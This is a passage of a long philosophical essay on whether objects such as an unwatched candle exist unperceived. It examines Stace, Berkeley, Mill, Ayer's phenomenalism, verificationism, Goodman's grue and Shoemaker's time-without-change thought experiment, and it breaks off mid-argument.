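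PossibleAaran concedes too much here. A camera is not a person, and gurugeorge points out that it might take a picture that nobody ever sees. If the picture shows that there was paper in the drawer at that moment, it shows that the paper existed while nobody was perceiving it. Stace's fourth premise is that we have no such cases. Concluding that the paper was also there between pictures would then be a fairly ordinary induction.

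A more careful doubter should deny that the camera counts as an observer. Someone who comes back and develops the film sees a strip with images of a flame on it. The strip is evidence of a flame only if it was in the camera all evening and light from the candle reached it, and both of these are claims about an empty room. PossibleAaran makes a similar reply to Marchesk, who had offered change in our absence as a reason to believe that things exist unperceived. PossibleAaran argues that we observe only a burning fire and later a burnt-out one, and that calling them a single fire that changed assumes the fire lasted.

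This reply is correct but limited. An argument that the candle existed while I was out cannot use "The candle burned down while I was out" as a premise, but it can use "I saw 20 cm of candle at eight and 14 cm at eleven", because a defender of vanishing accepts that too. The calculation with the ruler used only those two measurements.

### Replies to Stace

Mind published two replies within three months, one by Stedman and Acton (1934), in *Mr. Stace's “Refutation of Realism”*, and the other by Aldrich (1934), in *A Reply to Mr. Stace's “Refutation of Realism”*. The argument has had a long life since. Patterson Brown returned to it in 1971 in *Stace's refutation of realism*, and Aaran Burns put the question again in 2018 in *Can I Know that Anything Exists Unperceived?*

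Greene (1935), in *A Critical Examination of Mr. Stace's Solipsism*, calls Stace's position solipsism, the view that only oneself exists or that one can know of nothing else. Stace's argument does not say this, because it is about things that nobody perceives, but the same steps do seem to threaten belief in other minds. I never feel another person's headache, and nothing I see them do entails that they have one. However, I have observed my own headaches and how I behave when I have them, which gives me a basis for inferring that others have headaches, though induction from a single person is weak. On Stace's account, the induction to unperceived candles has no observed cases to support it.

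That account may be wrong. Nobody has observed a case of unperceived existence, but if induction required an observed case of something unobserved, we could never learn anything new from it. Nobody has examined an unexamined raven either, yet zoologists conclude that unexamined ravens are black, because the property they are extending is blackness, which they have seen many times. Similarly, someone who has timed a hundred candles burning at 2 cm an hour can extend that rate to a candle in an empty room.

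Stace's defender can answer that a hundred timed candles support only the prediction that this one will measure 14 cm at eleven. As with the embers, that prediction could come true whether or not anything was in the room at half past nine. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the argument from one about lacking a sample of unperceived things to one about a rival hypothesis that makes the same predictions and so fits every sample we could have.

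Another problem with PossibleAaran's shorter version is that it would rule out a good deal of science. As PossibleAaran remarks, looking at a sheet of paper does not reveal that it consists of atoms. Chemists still have excellent reasons to think that it does, although none of them has been aware of an atom as we are aware of a white rectangle. They compared hypotheses and asked which best explained what they could see. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. It is neither a deduction nor a simple generalisation from cases, so premises 3 and 4 do not cover it. PossibleAaran suspects that opponents have such an inference in mind and complains that they never spell it out. The complaint is fair, because the atomic explanation made new predictions that people could test, whereas a matched rival makes all the same predictions as the continuity hypothesis.

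Another reply is that we sometimes perceive things as existing unperceived. *Perception of Continued Existence Unperceived*, by the philosopher Bill Brewer, starts from this idea. When I step behind a pillar and lose sight of a candle, it seems to me that the pillar has got in the way, not that the candle has gone. Perhaps a description of my experience that left this out would be inaccurate. But the candle would look just as lasting if a rival view that predicted the same observations were true, so its looking that way doesn't favor either view.

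The predicament is less of an obstacle than it first appears. PessimisticIdealism claims that to know whether a thing is independent of being known, one would have to know it while not knowing it, which is a contradiction. A contributor called StreetlightX replies that we don't need to see the back of a screen to know that we can't see it. We only need to know something about how sight works. Mathematics provides a stronger case. There are infinitely many whole numbers and people have thought of only finitely many, so there are some that nobody has ever thought of, even though nobody can name one without thinking of it. It is therefore possible to know that there are things of some kind that nobody has ever had in mind, but we have no similar proof for candles.

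### No test and no reason

PessimisticIdealism concludes that realism is "untenable". Another contributor, Pfhorrest, objects that realism could be true even if we cannot know whether it is. Stace's premises count equally against the belief that things stop existing when unperceived. Nobody perceives that an unperceived candle is absent, no description of what people perceive entails that it is, and nobody has observed a sample of things failing to exist while unperceived. A person who accepted the whole argument should therefore have no opinion about whether the candle still exists.

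PossibleAaran compares the belief that things exist unperceived to a belief that there is a unicorn on Mars. The comparison makes continuity look worse than it is. We have reasons to think there are no unicorns on Mars, since it has almost no oxygen and nothing for them to eat, but we have no comparable reason to think that candles vanish when no one perceives them.

*Agrippa's trilemma* (Burns, 2020) defends a sceptic who asks only for some reason, however weak, to believe a thing rather than its opposite. Observation cannot provide even that in favour of continuity over a matched rival, but not every reason is an observation. For example, "the candle burned all evening" and "the candle burned all evening, and an undetectable gnome danced beside it" fit exactly the same observations. Yet the second cannot be more probable than the first, because it is true only if the first is true and there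 was also a gnome. Anyone who gives the gnome some chance of not being there should think the first more probable.

That example shows only that "no reason" does not follow from "no test". It does not show which hypothesis about the candle to favor, because the matched rival contradicts the continuity hypothesis about the candle's state at half past nine rather than just adding something to it. The matched rival does seem more complicated, but whether this makes it less likely to be true is a separate question.

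Until someone answers it, what we should conclude from looking depends on the probabilities we start with. Suppose one person gives continuity a probability of 50%, all the simple rivals together 49%, and the matched rival 1%. Evidence from rulers, neighbours and nails then rules out every simple rival. Only the 50% and the 1% remain, so continuity rises to 50/51, or about 98%. Someone else starts with 10% for continuity, 80% for the simple rivals and 10% for the matched one. After the same evidence, this person gives continuity and the matched rival 50% each. Both people should now believe in continuity more firmly than before, but they still disagree, and watching more candles will not bring them closer to agreement.

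## Does "it exists unseen" say more than what someone would see?

Suppose two people agree about everything that anyone would see, hear or measure in the candle's room, but argue about whether the candle was there at half past nine. Their argument somewhat resembles Albert and Barry's about whether the falling tree makes a sound, and perhaps they too have nothing to disagree about. If "the candle existed while nobody was looking" just means that anyone who had looked would have seen a candle, then a matched rival just restates the continuity hypothesis, and nobody would need evidence to choose between them.

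Berkeley came close to this view. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he writes that when he is in his study and says his writing table exists, he means that he sees and feels it. When he is out, he means that he might perceive it if he were there, or that another spirit (his word for a mind) is perceiving it. He can find no further meaning in "exists" when people apply it to tables, sounds or smells. For such things, he says, to be (*esse*) is to be perceived (*percipi*).

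Berkeley holds that a table in an empty room exists because a visitor would see it. This doesn't fit well with his claim that to be is to be perceived, because the first idea would let the table exist at midnight with nobody perceiving it.

### Why Berkeley thinks that tables are ideas

Berkeley argues that we perceive houses and mountains, and that we perceive only our own ideas or sensations, so houses and mountains must be ideas or collections of ideas. On his view, an idea cannot exist unperceived, just as a pain cannot exist unfelt, so a house cannot exist unperceived either.

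The obvious reply is that we perceive houses indirectly, by having ideas that resemble them. Berkeley answers that an idea can resemble only another idea, because it makes no sense to call a colour similar to something invisible. He adds that we could never know about the supposed originals. A mind that had all our sensations in the same order, but with no bodies to cause them, would have the same reasons we have for believing in bodies. Our sensations therefore don't favour either view, so this argument also counts against anyone who claims to know that there are no such bodies. To rule them out, Berkeley needs a further argument that the idea of an unperceived body is incoherent.

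Berkeley says he will give up his whole case if you can even conceive of a thing existing unperceived. If you imagine trees in a park or books in a closet with nobody there, he replies that you are still thinking of them. To meet his challenge, you would have to conceive of them existing unconceived, which is a contradiction.

Lisa Downing, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*, follows George Pitcher in tracing the mistake to a confusion between what we think with and what we think of. A painting can show a desert with nobody in it, even though someone had to paint it. Similarly, I need a thought to imagine a lone tree, but the thought is not part of the scene I imagine. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that a tree has to be thought of, not that it has to be perceived. A person in London can think of a tree in Dublin without perceiving it.

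Kenneth Winkler reads Berkeley more charitably, as claiming that nobody has ever experienced a thing's being unconceived, so nobody has an idea that could represent it. This assumes that we can think only with ideas that come whole from experience. Price gives a good reason to doubt that in *The As-if Theory*, a chapter of his book on Hume. We know what it is to sense something, so we know what "unsensed" means. We also know what a brown patch is and what it is for one to last for a while. By combining these ideas, we can understand the description of a brown patch that lasts while nobody senses it, even if we can never find out whether there are any.

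### Does the furniture flicker?

Berkeley expected people to object that, on his view, the chairs in the parlour vanish when he shuts his eyes and come back when he opens them. He first asks what the objectors mean by a chair that exists unperceived, since he can find no meaning in it. He then says that they are no better off. Most philosophers of the time agreed that colours exist only while someone perceives them, so for them too everything visible vanishes when the eyes close. Medieval theologians had taught that God keeps the world in existence by creating it anew at every moment. Berkeley points out only after these replies that his principles don't imply that the chairs vanish and come back anyway, because "there may be some other spirit" that perceives them when we do not.

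Many people know this answer from a pair of limericks. In one, a young man finds it odd that a tree continues to exist when no one is in the quad. In the other, God replies that he is always there. The limericks suggest an argument for the existence of God: the tree exists when no human perceives it, nothing of the kind can exist unperceived, and so a nonhuman mind must perceive it.

Scholars dispute whether Berkeley relied on this argument. Bennett (1965), in *Berkeley and God*, found it only once in Berkeley's two main works, in two short sentences of the *Three Dialogues* (1713). Bennett points out that Berkeley had no right to its starting point, since on Berkeley's own view we have no grounds for believing in trees we do not perceive unless we already know that some other mind perceives them. He thinks Berkeley slipped because "depend" has two senses. What I see when I open my eyes does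 not depend on me in the sense that I do not cause it. Berkeley seems to have concluded that it also does not depend on me for its existence, and so can exist outside my mind.

Geoffrey Warnock wrote that Berkeley thought it absurd to doubt that the furniture in an empty room exists. Bennett replies that Warnock's quotation comes from the passage in which Berkeley refuses to call the flickering absurd. In Bennett's view, Berkeley cared a lot about whether things are real or imaginary, and hardly at all about whether they continue to exist. Downing gives the *Dialogues* more weight, and thinks that Berkeley there very clearly uses God to keep things in existence. Bennett's reading fits the cautious "may" of 1710 better, but the *Dialogues* do contain the argument, though only briefly.

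It is also hard to say how God's perception could keep an unseen table in existence. Berkeley held that God has no sensations, so God cannot have our idea of a brown table. God's ideas are eternal, but tables begin and cease to exist. God also has ideas of every possible table, including those nobody ever made. Charles McCracken suggested that an unperceived table exists as God's decree that anyone who enters the room will see one. But a decree is not a perceived thing, so the table itself would still go in and out of existence. Winkler adds that God cannot decide something without an idea of what he is deciding. Downing combines these suggestions and concludes that, for Berkeley, a table exists at midnight if and only if God has an idea corresponding to a decision that anyone suitably placed then would have the experience we call seeing a table.

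That definition still includes the conditional about what a person would see, and Berkeley sometimes relied on the conditional alone. Critics objected that nobody perceives the earth moving, so on his principles it does not move. He answered that when astronomers say it moves, they mean that we would see it travelling among the planets if we stood at a suitable distance from the earth and the sun. He treated the works of a closed watch similarly. He held that God could turn the hands without any works inside, but that God acts by regular laws, so anyone who opens a working watch will find wheels.

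### Possibilities of sensation

John Stuart Mill (1865) kept the conditionals and left out God. In *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, a chapter of his book on the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton, he sees a piece of white paper on a table and goes into another room. He no longer has the sensations the paper gave him, but he believes that he would have them again if he went back, and that this has been true at every moment since he left. Mill thinks that this is all he believes. He also believes that Calcutta would still exist if everyone there suddenly left or died. When he examines this belief, he finds only that he expects to have the usual sensations if someone carried him to the banks of the river Hooghly.

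Mill defines matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation". By "permanent" he means that these possibilities are "conditional certainties" rather than vague possibilities, like that of rain next month. They can still change. When a fire goes out while everyone is asleep, a possibility of warmth and light ends, and when corn ripens in an empty field, a possibility of food begins. The possibilities come in groups, so seeing one side of a table tells us what we would see from the other side and what we would feel if we touched it. Other people can count on them too. My neighbour never has my sensations, but we can both expect to see the same paper on the same table.

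Mill agrees with Hume that the belief in lasting objects grows out of the order of our sensations, and he explains how in much the same way. But Hume thought the ordinary belief was false, while Mill thinks it is true when properly understood. In Mill's view, people go wrong only when they suppose that something lies behind the possibilities of sensation. John Skorupski, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (1998), explains that Mill accepted that people tend to extend the laws of experience to things beyond all experience, but denied that they were entitled to.

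### Ayer and the locked room

In 1936 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer turned this into a thesis about language. He had visited the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of unanswerable questions, and had adopted their verificationism. This is the view that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on its truth. Ayer used it against statements such as "the Absolute enters into evolution", which no observation would make more or less likely.

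Tables pass this test. Phenomenalism holds that statements about them, like all statements about physical objects, are statements about actual and possible experiences. Berkeley had said that a table is a collection of ideas, which raises the question of whether the collection exists when no one perceives it. Ayer, by contrast, made a claim about what sentences mean, and by 1940 he was treating even sense-data as a way of talking. According to Peter Charles List's thesis on perception, Ayer held that sense-data were not a special kind of object, and that the language of sense-data was one of several a philosopher could choose, though the best one.

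Take the sentence "There is a table in the locked room." A phenomenalist might begin to translate it like this:

1. If someone seemed to unlock the door and look in, they would see a brown shape with four legs.
2. If they then seemed to reach towards it, they would feel something hard and flat.
3. If they seemed to walk around it, the shape would change gradually and end up as it began.
4. If they seemed to close their eyes for a minute and open them, they would see the same shape again.

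The word "seemed" is needed because doors, keys and hands are physical objects too. If a translation mentioned a real door, that reference would still need translating.

Someone might say that there is no table in the room, although anyone who looked would find one. For a phenomenalist, this is like saying that I have no money in my bank account, although the bank will pay any cheque I write for up to £500. Having £500 in the account just means that the bank will pay those cheques. It doesn't require particular coins to be kept there for me. If tables are like bank balances, the defender of a matched rival has contradicted themselves, and there is no question left for evidence to settle.

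### Does anything about experience follow?

If the sentence about the table means the same as the list, then each item on the list must follow from that sentence. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued in *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948) that none of them does. He was arguing against C. I. Lewis, who thought that "There is a doorknob in front of me" entails that if I seem to see a doorknob and seem to reach for it, then in all probability I will feel it.

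Chisholm's argument relies on the fact that if a conclusion follows from a statement, it still follows when we add more information. "Anna has three sons" entails "Anna has children", whatever else we learn about her. Now suppose there is a doorknob in front of me, but my hands are paralysed and I have the delusion that I am moving them. If I seem to reach for the doorknob, I should not expect to feel it. So the doorknob's being there does not by itself entail that I would feel it if I seemed to reach for it. In the same way, the table may be in the locked room while the visitor sees nothing because the lamp is out.

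Lewis replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). A phenomenalist can defend the view by relying on the words "in all probability", because new information can change a probability without showing that the earlier one was wrong. Suppose that visitors who look at a table see it 99% of the time in good light and 1% of the time in the dark, and that 5% of visits to ordinary rooms are in the dark. The probability that a visitor will see the table is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 94%. If we learn that the lamp is out, the probability drops to 1%, but 94% was correct given what we knew before.

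That answers Chisholm's logical point, but the translation still fails. If the same table were in a disused mine, where 99% of visits take place in the dark, the probability that a visitor would see it would be 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. The table is there in both cases. The 94% depended on the lamps as well as the table, and "there is a table" does not mention lamps.

A phenomenalist can add the lamp to the list by saying that if someone seemed to look *and the light was on*, they would see a brown shape. But a lamp is a physical object, so this clause needs translating too. Allan (2016) points out in *The Existence of Mind-Independent Physical Objects* that its translation will mention further conditions, such as the health of the visitor's eyes, which will need translating in turn. Sometimes the process is circular. We need the laws of optics to say what an astronomer would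 see if Venus orbits the Sun, but saying what someone would see if those laws are true may require the laws of gravity that govern planets, because gravity bends light.

By 1940, Ayer accepted that no finite list of statements about sense-data is exactly equivalent to a statement about a table. A phenomenalist can still say that its meaning lies in the whole endless pattern of such statements, even if nobody can write it down. We understand "whole number" without being able to list the whole numbers, so this is not absurd. But for whole numbers, we have a rule for producing the next one. According to Allan, the only rule anyone has for producing the next conditional about Venus is to start with the planet, work out where it is, follow the light to the eye, and see what results.

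Price offers phenomenalists some help here, at least with ordinary things. In *The As-if Theory*, he applies his account of how we fill gaps in experience to a tail sticking out from behind a sofa. We say things are as if a cat were there, rather than a sewing machine, because we have seen whole cats before. So we can learn the conditionals about cats and tables from experiences without gaps, and need not already know that hidden cats exist. This will not work for Venus, which nobody has watched up close through a whole orbit.

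### Can a mere possibility warm a chimney?

While the fire burns in the empty room, a neighbour touches the chimney outside and finds it warm. We would naturally say the fire is warming the bricks, but on Mill's account the unwatched fire is only a possibility of sensation, and a merely possible fire does not seem able to warm anything. Allan gives the example of a radio. Nobody sees the radio waves or electrons that produce the music, so for a phenomenalist they are only possibilities, but the music is actual.

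Phenomenalists reply that the objection assumes causes must push things. Mill held that a cause is just what regularly comes before its effect. On this view, "the fire warmed the chimney" means that whenever someone could have had the experiences of a fire in the grate, someone could soon afterwards have had the experience of a warm chimney. The neighbour actually has that second experience, and this doesn't require a possibility to act on the bricks.

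This is a respectable account of what scientists look for, and Berkeley had said much the same. But Mill noticed that very few regularities hold between one actual sensation and another. Hume, for example, heard the door creak without seeing it. Most regularities hold among groups of possible sensations, with only an occasional actual one. So if only actual sensations are real, almost all of the world's order consists of truths about what would have happened. Skorupski finds a deeper problem. Mill also believed that minds are part of nature and that our sensations have causes in the world around us, but if objects are only markers for possible sensations, nothing out there could cause our sensations.

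### What makes the conditional true?

The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected to the translation itself in *Empirical Propositions and Hypothetical Statements* (1950). "There is a table in the next room" is categorical, meaning that it states how things are. "If someone went in, they would see a table" is hypothetical, meaning that it states how things would be if something else happened. If nobody goes in, the hypothetical describes no event. Yumatle's *Isaiah Berlin's Anti-Reductionism* (2012) quotes Berlin as saying that in ordinary language no direct translation from categoricals into hypotheticals is, as a general rule, "a correct analysis of, or substitute for them".

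Phenomenalists can reply that grammar is a poor guide to meaning. "This glass is fragile" sounds categorical too, but it means roughly that the glass would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, "I have £500 in the bank" means roughly that the bank would pay me £500 if I asked. Yet in both cases an actual fact makes the conditional true. The glass would break because of how its atoms are joined now, while it sits on the shelf. The bank would pay because it has an entry in its records, and if two customers have different balances, their entries differ. If one locked room contains a table and another is empty, a visitor would see different things in them. Most people would explain this by saying that there is a table in one of them. A phenomenalist cannot, because on that view "there is a table in it" only restates what a visitor would see.

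Berkeley could explain the difference between the two rooms by God's different decisions about them. Mill gave up that explanation without replacing it. A phenomenalist can fairly reply that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that even physicists accept some laws without knowing why they hold. But physicists stop at a few laws that cover every table, while the phenomenalist has to accept a separate unexplained fact for every unvisited room. Believing in such facts isn't contradictory, but it leaves phenomenalism at least as puzzling as the view that the table exists unseen.

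The translation becomes stranger for times before there were any observers. Allan mentions the first hydrogen atoms, which formed some 370,000 years after the big bang. Saying that they existed would then mean saying what a person would have seen in a place where no person could have survived for an instant. Astronomers' reasons for believing in the atoms, if good, are reasons to believe that the atoms were there. It is much less clear what we can infer from those reasons about what someone able to survive there would have seen.

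### A cake in the Sun

A verificationist can give up on translating sentences about tables into sentences about what someone would see, and still insist that continuity and rivals that predict the same observations differ only in words, because no possible observation bears on the difference. So the verificationist's rule about meaning needs a defense that doesn't depend on those translations.

The verification principle is hard to state. If a statement is meaningful only when observation could settle it for certain, too many statements turn out to be meaningless. Berlin (1954), in *Aristotelian Society Synopses*, lists general statements such as "All men are mortal", statements about material objects and other people's minds, and hypothetical statements. Losing hypothetical statements is a problem for anyone who wants to be both a verificationist and a phenomenalist. The phenomenalist translates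 "The table was in the locked room at half past nine" into a statement about what a visitor would have seen, but nobody looked into the room then, so nobody can now verify that statement.

Ayer therefore required only that observation be able to make a statement more or less probable. He tried to make this precise in 1936 by counting a statement as meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation that those premises do not entail on their own. But any sentence can meet this condition, as Ayer admitted in 1946. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this page is white" together entail that the page is white, which the premise alone does not. Ayer tightened the rule, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that, for any statement, the new version counts either it or its denial as meaningful. Reichenbach tried instead to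 use probability to say when two statements differ in meaning.

Yudkowsky's example in *The Fabric of Real Things* suggests that a better formula wouldn't solve the problem. His example is the claim that on 22 March 2003, the particles at the centre of the Sun spontaneously and briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nothing that anyone will ever experience depends on whether this happened, but we understand the claim perfectly well. It describes positions the particles could have been in, and it is false because they weren't in them.

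A verificationist can answer that the cake is observable in principle, since an observer who could survive at 15 million degrees would have seen whether it was there. This answer works because the rule is about possible observations. The example refutes only a stricter rule, which counts just the observations people can really make. But suppose the claim is that a cake formed and would have dispersed before any possible observer could detect it. Now no possible observation bears on the claim. It is sillier than before, but it still seems to make sense, because we know what a cake is, what it is to form, and what it is to escape detection. Price's account of the unsensed brown patch applies here too. He says that when philosophers call such statements "meaningless", they use the word in a technical sense, to mean that nobody can verify them, and we can discover that about a statement only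 once we understand it. Berlin makes the same point about verification in general, that we have to know what a sentence means before we can look for a way to test it.

Yudkowsky suggests replacing the verification rule with one about causes. Under this rule, a statement can be true or false if it is about things we could reach by following links of cause and effect from ourselves, in either direction. The cake passes because the Sun's particles have affected us, and so does the table in the locked room, because someone saw it before locking the door. This rule seems more sensible, but it doesn't establish that the table is still there. Yudkowsky says we know a link leads forward to the unseen spaceship because we have previously observed that objects continue to exist. But people have observed only that objects continue while somebody watches, and that they are there again when somebody comes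 back.

### The looks that nobody took

The question about unseen things therefore seems to be a real one. "The candle was there at half past nine" and "there was no candle, but anyone who looked would have found one" are different claims, and we can understand both, even though no observation supports one over the other. If phenomenalism were true, they would make the same claim, but the table in the mine and the two locked rooms are good reasons to think that phenomenalism is false.

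Even a phenomenalist faces the problem of unobserved states. Suppose "the candle was there at half past nine" means only that a visitor at half past nine would have seen it, and suppose no visitor came. Someone could propose that the room would have looked empty to anyone who had come in at that minute, although every visit anyone actually makes, to any room, goes as we would expect. This proposal matches the continuity hypothesis on every observation people ever make, and differs only on one they could have made but didn't. To reject it, the phenomenalist has to argue from the times when people looked to the times when nobody did.

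## Can what we have seen be a fair sample of what we have not?

People who think that the candle burned in the empty room usually reason that candles burn steadily whenever anyone watches them, so this one presumably did the same while nobody was there. They may add, correctly, that we cannot expect better evidence than this, since nobody can watch an unwatched candle. But the best evidence available can still be poor.

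Written out, the argument is a simple induction about the minutes between someone lighting a candle and someone blowing it out:

1. In every such minute that anybody has watched, the candle was there and was burning at about 2 cm an hour.
2. So in every such minute, watched or not, the candle is there and is burning at about 2 cm an hour.

The argument treats the watched minutes as a sample of all the minutes. The sample is enormous and contains no exceptions. The argument avoids Stace's objection because it only extends an observed rate of burning, but it faces two others, one from Hume and one from sampling theory.

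### More regularity than anyone perceives

Suppose someone hears a door creak a hundred times. Sixty times they are facing the door and see it move, and the other forty times they are facing the fire. They have seen the door move with only 60% of the creaks, yet they believe it moves every time.

Hume objects that this belief contains more regularity than the experience behind it. He holds that all our reasoning about matters of fact comes from habit, and habits from repeated perceptions. A habit therefore cannot be more regular than the perceptions that produced it. To get from sixty sightings to a hundred movements, we would need "a habit acquir'd by what was never present to the mind", which Hume thinks is a contradiction. He concludes that the imagination must add something. That may explain why we believe in the other forty movements, but it gives us no reason to think they happened.

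Price replies in *Hume's Theory of the External World* that failing to see the door when we hear the creak with our backs to it is different from seeing that the door is absent. If a gap in our view counted as contrary evidence, someone who saw a cat in one corner of a room and later in another would have to conclude that some cats vanish in one place and reappear elsewhere. For Price, the only logical problem here is the general problem of induction. The person at the fireside looked on sixty occasions, saw the door move every time, and extends this finding to the other forty as they would any other.

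Price is right that the forty occasions are not counterexamples, but leaving them out is safe only if facing the fire made no difference to the door. If a surgeon operates on a hundred patients and sixty come back a year later in good health, it would be unfair to count the other forty as failures. It would also be wrong to report a success rate of 100%, because patients who have died do not come back for check-ups. The surgeon can telephone the missing patients' families to find out what happened, but we have no similar way to check on a door that no one was watching.

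### Emeralds that are green and grue

The surgeon's sample is unreliable because everyone in it was well enough to return, and that is connected with what the surgeon wants to know. The candle sample has a similar weakness, because somebody was watching during every minute of it and we want to know whether watching matters. A larger sample would not help, because somebody would have been watching during the extra minutes too.

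The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which makes the difficulty precise. *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) uses a version in which a thing is grue if it is observed and green, or unobserved and blue. Every emerald that anyone has seen has been green, and therefore also grue. So our evidence that all emeralds are green fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well, and if all emeralds are grue, the unseen ones are blue.

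Goodman's original definition included a date. A thing was grue if it was green and observed before that date, or blue and not observed before it. People could test that version by waiting for the date to pass and then digging up a new emerald. This test doesn't work for the version without a date, because an emerald counts as observed as soon as anyone looks at it.

We can do the same with candles. Call a minute "lit" if there is a flame in the room. Call it "glit" if somebody is watching and there is a flame, or if nobody is watching and there is no flame. Every minute in our sample was both lit and glit. Concluding that all minutes are lit implies that there was a flame in the empty room at half past nine, while concluding that they are all glit implies that there was none. The same rule yields both conclusions from the same observations. The second is the hypothesis that candles vanish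 when nobody is looking, which becomes a matched rival with the usual adjustments.

Whether a word's definition mentions observation depends on which words a speaker starts with, so we can't reject "grue" and "glit" just because their definitions mention it and those of "green" and "lit" seem not to. Goodman made this point by introducing a second word, "bleen", for things that are observed and blue, or unobserved and green. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen things would have to define "green" in terms of observation, as "observed and grue, or unobserved and bleen".

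### What if nobody had looked?

In 1975 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a test based on the things in the sample instead of the words used to describe them. Whenever anyone opens a fridge, the light inside is on. We do not conclude that the light is always on, because we know that opening the door switches it on and that it would have been off if we had left the door shut.

Jackson's condition rules out an induction from observed things to all things of that kind if we know that the observed ones would have lacked the property had nobody observed them. The condition also applies to features other than observation. Someone who has seen lobsters only on restaurant plates cannot conclude that all lobsters are red, because they know those lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them.

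This condition separates green from grue. An emerald in a museum gets its colour from traces of metal in the crystal, so it would still have been green if nobody had ever seen it. An unobserved green emerald is not grue. We therefore know that the emeralds in our sample would not have been grue if nobody had observed them, and the induction to "all emeralds are grue" fails. They would still have been green, so the induction to "all emeralds are green" stands.

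Careful researchers reason in a similar way. A zoologist who has watched ravens through binoculars can conclude that the ravens in the next valley are black too, because watching a bird does not change its color. But to learn how often ravens call, the zoologist has to consider whether they call more when a person is near, and might leave a microphone in a tree to find out. In both cases, the zoologist relies on existing knowledge of birds and equipment.

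In the candle case, the condition lets us reject the induction to "glit" only if we know that a watched minute would not have been glit if nobody had been watching. That is true only if there would still have been a flame, which is what we hoped to learn by induction.

Someone who has no opinion about unwatched candles does not know that the flame would have gone, so Jackson's condition lets them conclude that all the minutes are lit. They do not know that the flame would have stayed either, so the condition also lets them conclude that all the minutes are glit. These conclusions contradict each other. The condition works for emeralds because we already have many beliefs about what stones are like when nobody is looking. If we doubt all such beliefs at once, we have nothing left to apply the condition with.

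Warren discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Adina Roskies. Someone who believes in grue emeralds can say that an observed emerald would have been blue if nobody had observed it, and Roskies argues that Jackson cannot claim to know otherwise without begging the question. Warren replies that we know what would have happened from our whole theory of the natural world, which people built through observation, induction and, above all, inference to the best explanation. We may rely on that theory unless everything is in question at once.

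This is a good answer to someone who introduces one strange word about gemstones, but it is less helpful here, because much of that theory is about what happens when nobody is looking, and that part is in question. Warren recognises that we must then defend our overall picture of physical reality, and thinks that explanatory reasons can do this. They may, but then our belief about the empty room rests on the explanation rather than on the sample alone.

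### Changing the way we look

We cannot do without an observer, but we can change who observes and how. A doctor who cannot find anyone who never drinks coffee can still compare people who drink ten cups a day with people who drink five or one. If their blood pressure is the same, we can reasonably expect much the same in someone who drinks none. Similarly, we can compare a candle that ten people watch through a window with one that a single person watches. We can try a steady stare and a quick glance, use a mirror, or have a toddler look instead of an adult. If observation affected candles in any ordinary way, we would expect at least one of these changes to make a difference, and as far as anyone can tell, none of them does.

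Inferring what happens with no observers from what happens with one is still risky. A corridor lamp with a motion sensor is as bright for one person as for ten, but goes off when the corridor is empty. Comparing large groups with small ones would never reveal that. Such comparisons are good evidence against effects that vary with the number of observers, but not against effects that depend only on whether anyone is there. We can discover that the lamp goes off by looking in from the street, where the sensor cannot detect us. But if a candle existed only while observed, looking at it from the street would keep it in existence, so we could not discover its absence this way.

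We can also vary when the gaps in observation come and how long they last. A candle ends up at the same height whichever part of its burning we miss, as we would expect from Price's account of gap-indifference. Someone could watch only the first hour of one candle, the second hour of another and the third hour of a third, so no stage is always hidden from us, unlike the far side of the Moon, which no one had seen before 1959.

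A coin makes this test stronger. Suppose that someone tosses it every minute for three hours and looks at the candle only when it lands heads. They look about ninety times and see a flame each time. If the flame had a 10% chance of being missing in any given minute, whether or not anyone looked, the probability of seeing it on all ninety occasions would be

$$0.9^{90} \approx 0.00008$$

or about 1 in 13,000. So it is very unlikely that the flame comes and goes by itself and that people just happen to look at the right times. If it is ever missing, its absences have to match the tails of a coin that has nothing else to do with candles. This leaves the possibility that looking itself makes the difference. The coin cannot test that, because every minute that gives us a result is a minute in which somebody looked.

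Instruments do not solve this problem. Film from an empty room is evidence of a flame only if the camera worked properly there. Suppose the film has agreed with what a person saw for a thousand minutes. A person was present for every one of those minutes, so trusting the camera when it is alone requires the same inference from observed to unobserved cases as believing that the candle burns when no one is looking. Checking the camera against a second one does not help, because we would have to trust the second camera on the same grounds.

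These tests are still worth doing, because they could have turned out differently. Old textiles fade under the lamps that let visitors see them, and people often behave better when they know someone is watching. We discovered such effects by changing the amount and kind of observation. We have used the same methods on candles and found no effect, which should make us more confident that observation does not affect candles in any of the ways it affects other things, although these tests cannot count against a matched rival.

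### A year that nobody could notice

All these tests involve events that somebody could have observed. In *Time Without Change* (1969), the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argues that ordinary induction could give people good reason to believe in an event that nobody could possibly observe while it was happening. He wanted to show that time could pass without anything changing, but his argument is also a test of how far we can generalize from a sample.

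Shoemaker imagines a world with three regions, A, B and C. From time to time, one region freezes for exactly a year. People in the other regions can see that nothing in it moves, grows or decays. Nobody can enter a region while it is frozen, but visitors who enter straight afterwards find that eggs laid just before the freeze are still fresh and that a glass of beer still has its foam. A man who was mid-sentence finishes it without noticing an interruption. But if he was looking into another region when the freeze began, he seems to see saplings there turn into full-grown trees in an instant.

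The inhabitants find from their records that region A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. So A and B should freeze together every twelfth year, A and C every fifteenth, and B and C every twentieth, and the people in the remaining region see that they do. By the same arithmetic, all three regions should freeze together every sixtieth year. Nobody would see this happen. Every clock would stop, and the last moment of the fifty-ninth year would seem to run straight into the first moment of the sixty-first. Shoemaker thinks the inhabitants would still have good grounds for believing a year had passed.

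They could also interpret their records without a total freeze. Perhaps each region follows its usual rule for 59 years, and then all three skip a freeze. The skipping rule predicts exactly what people observe:

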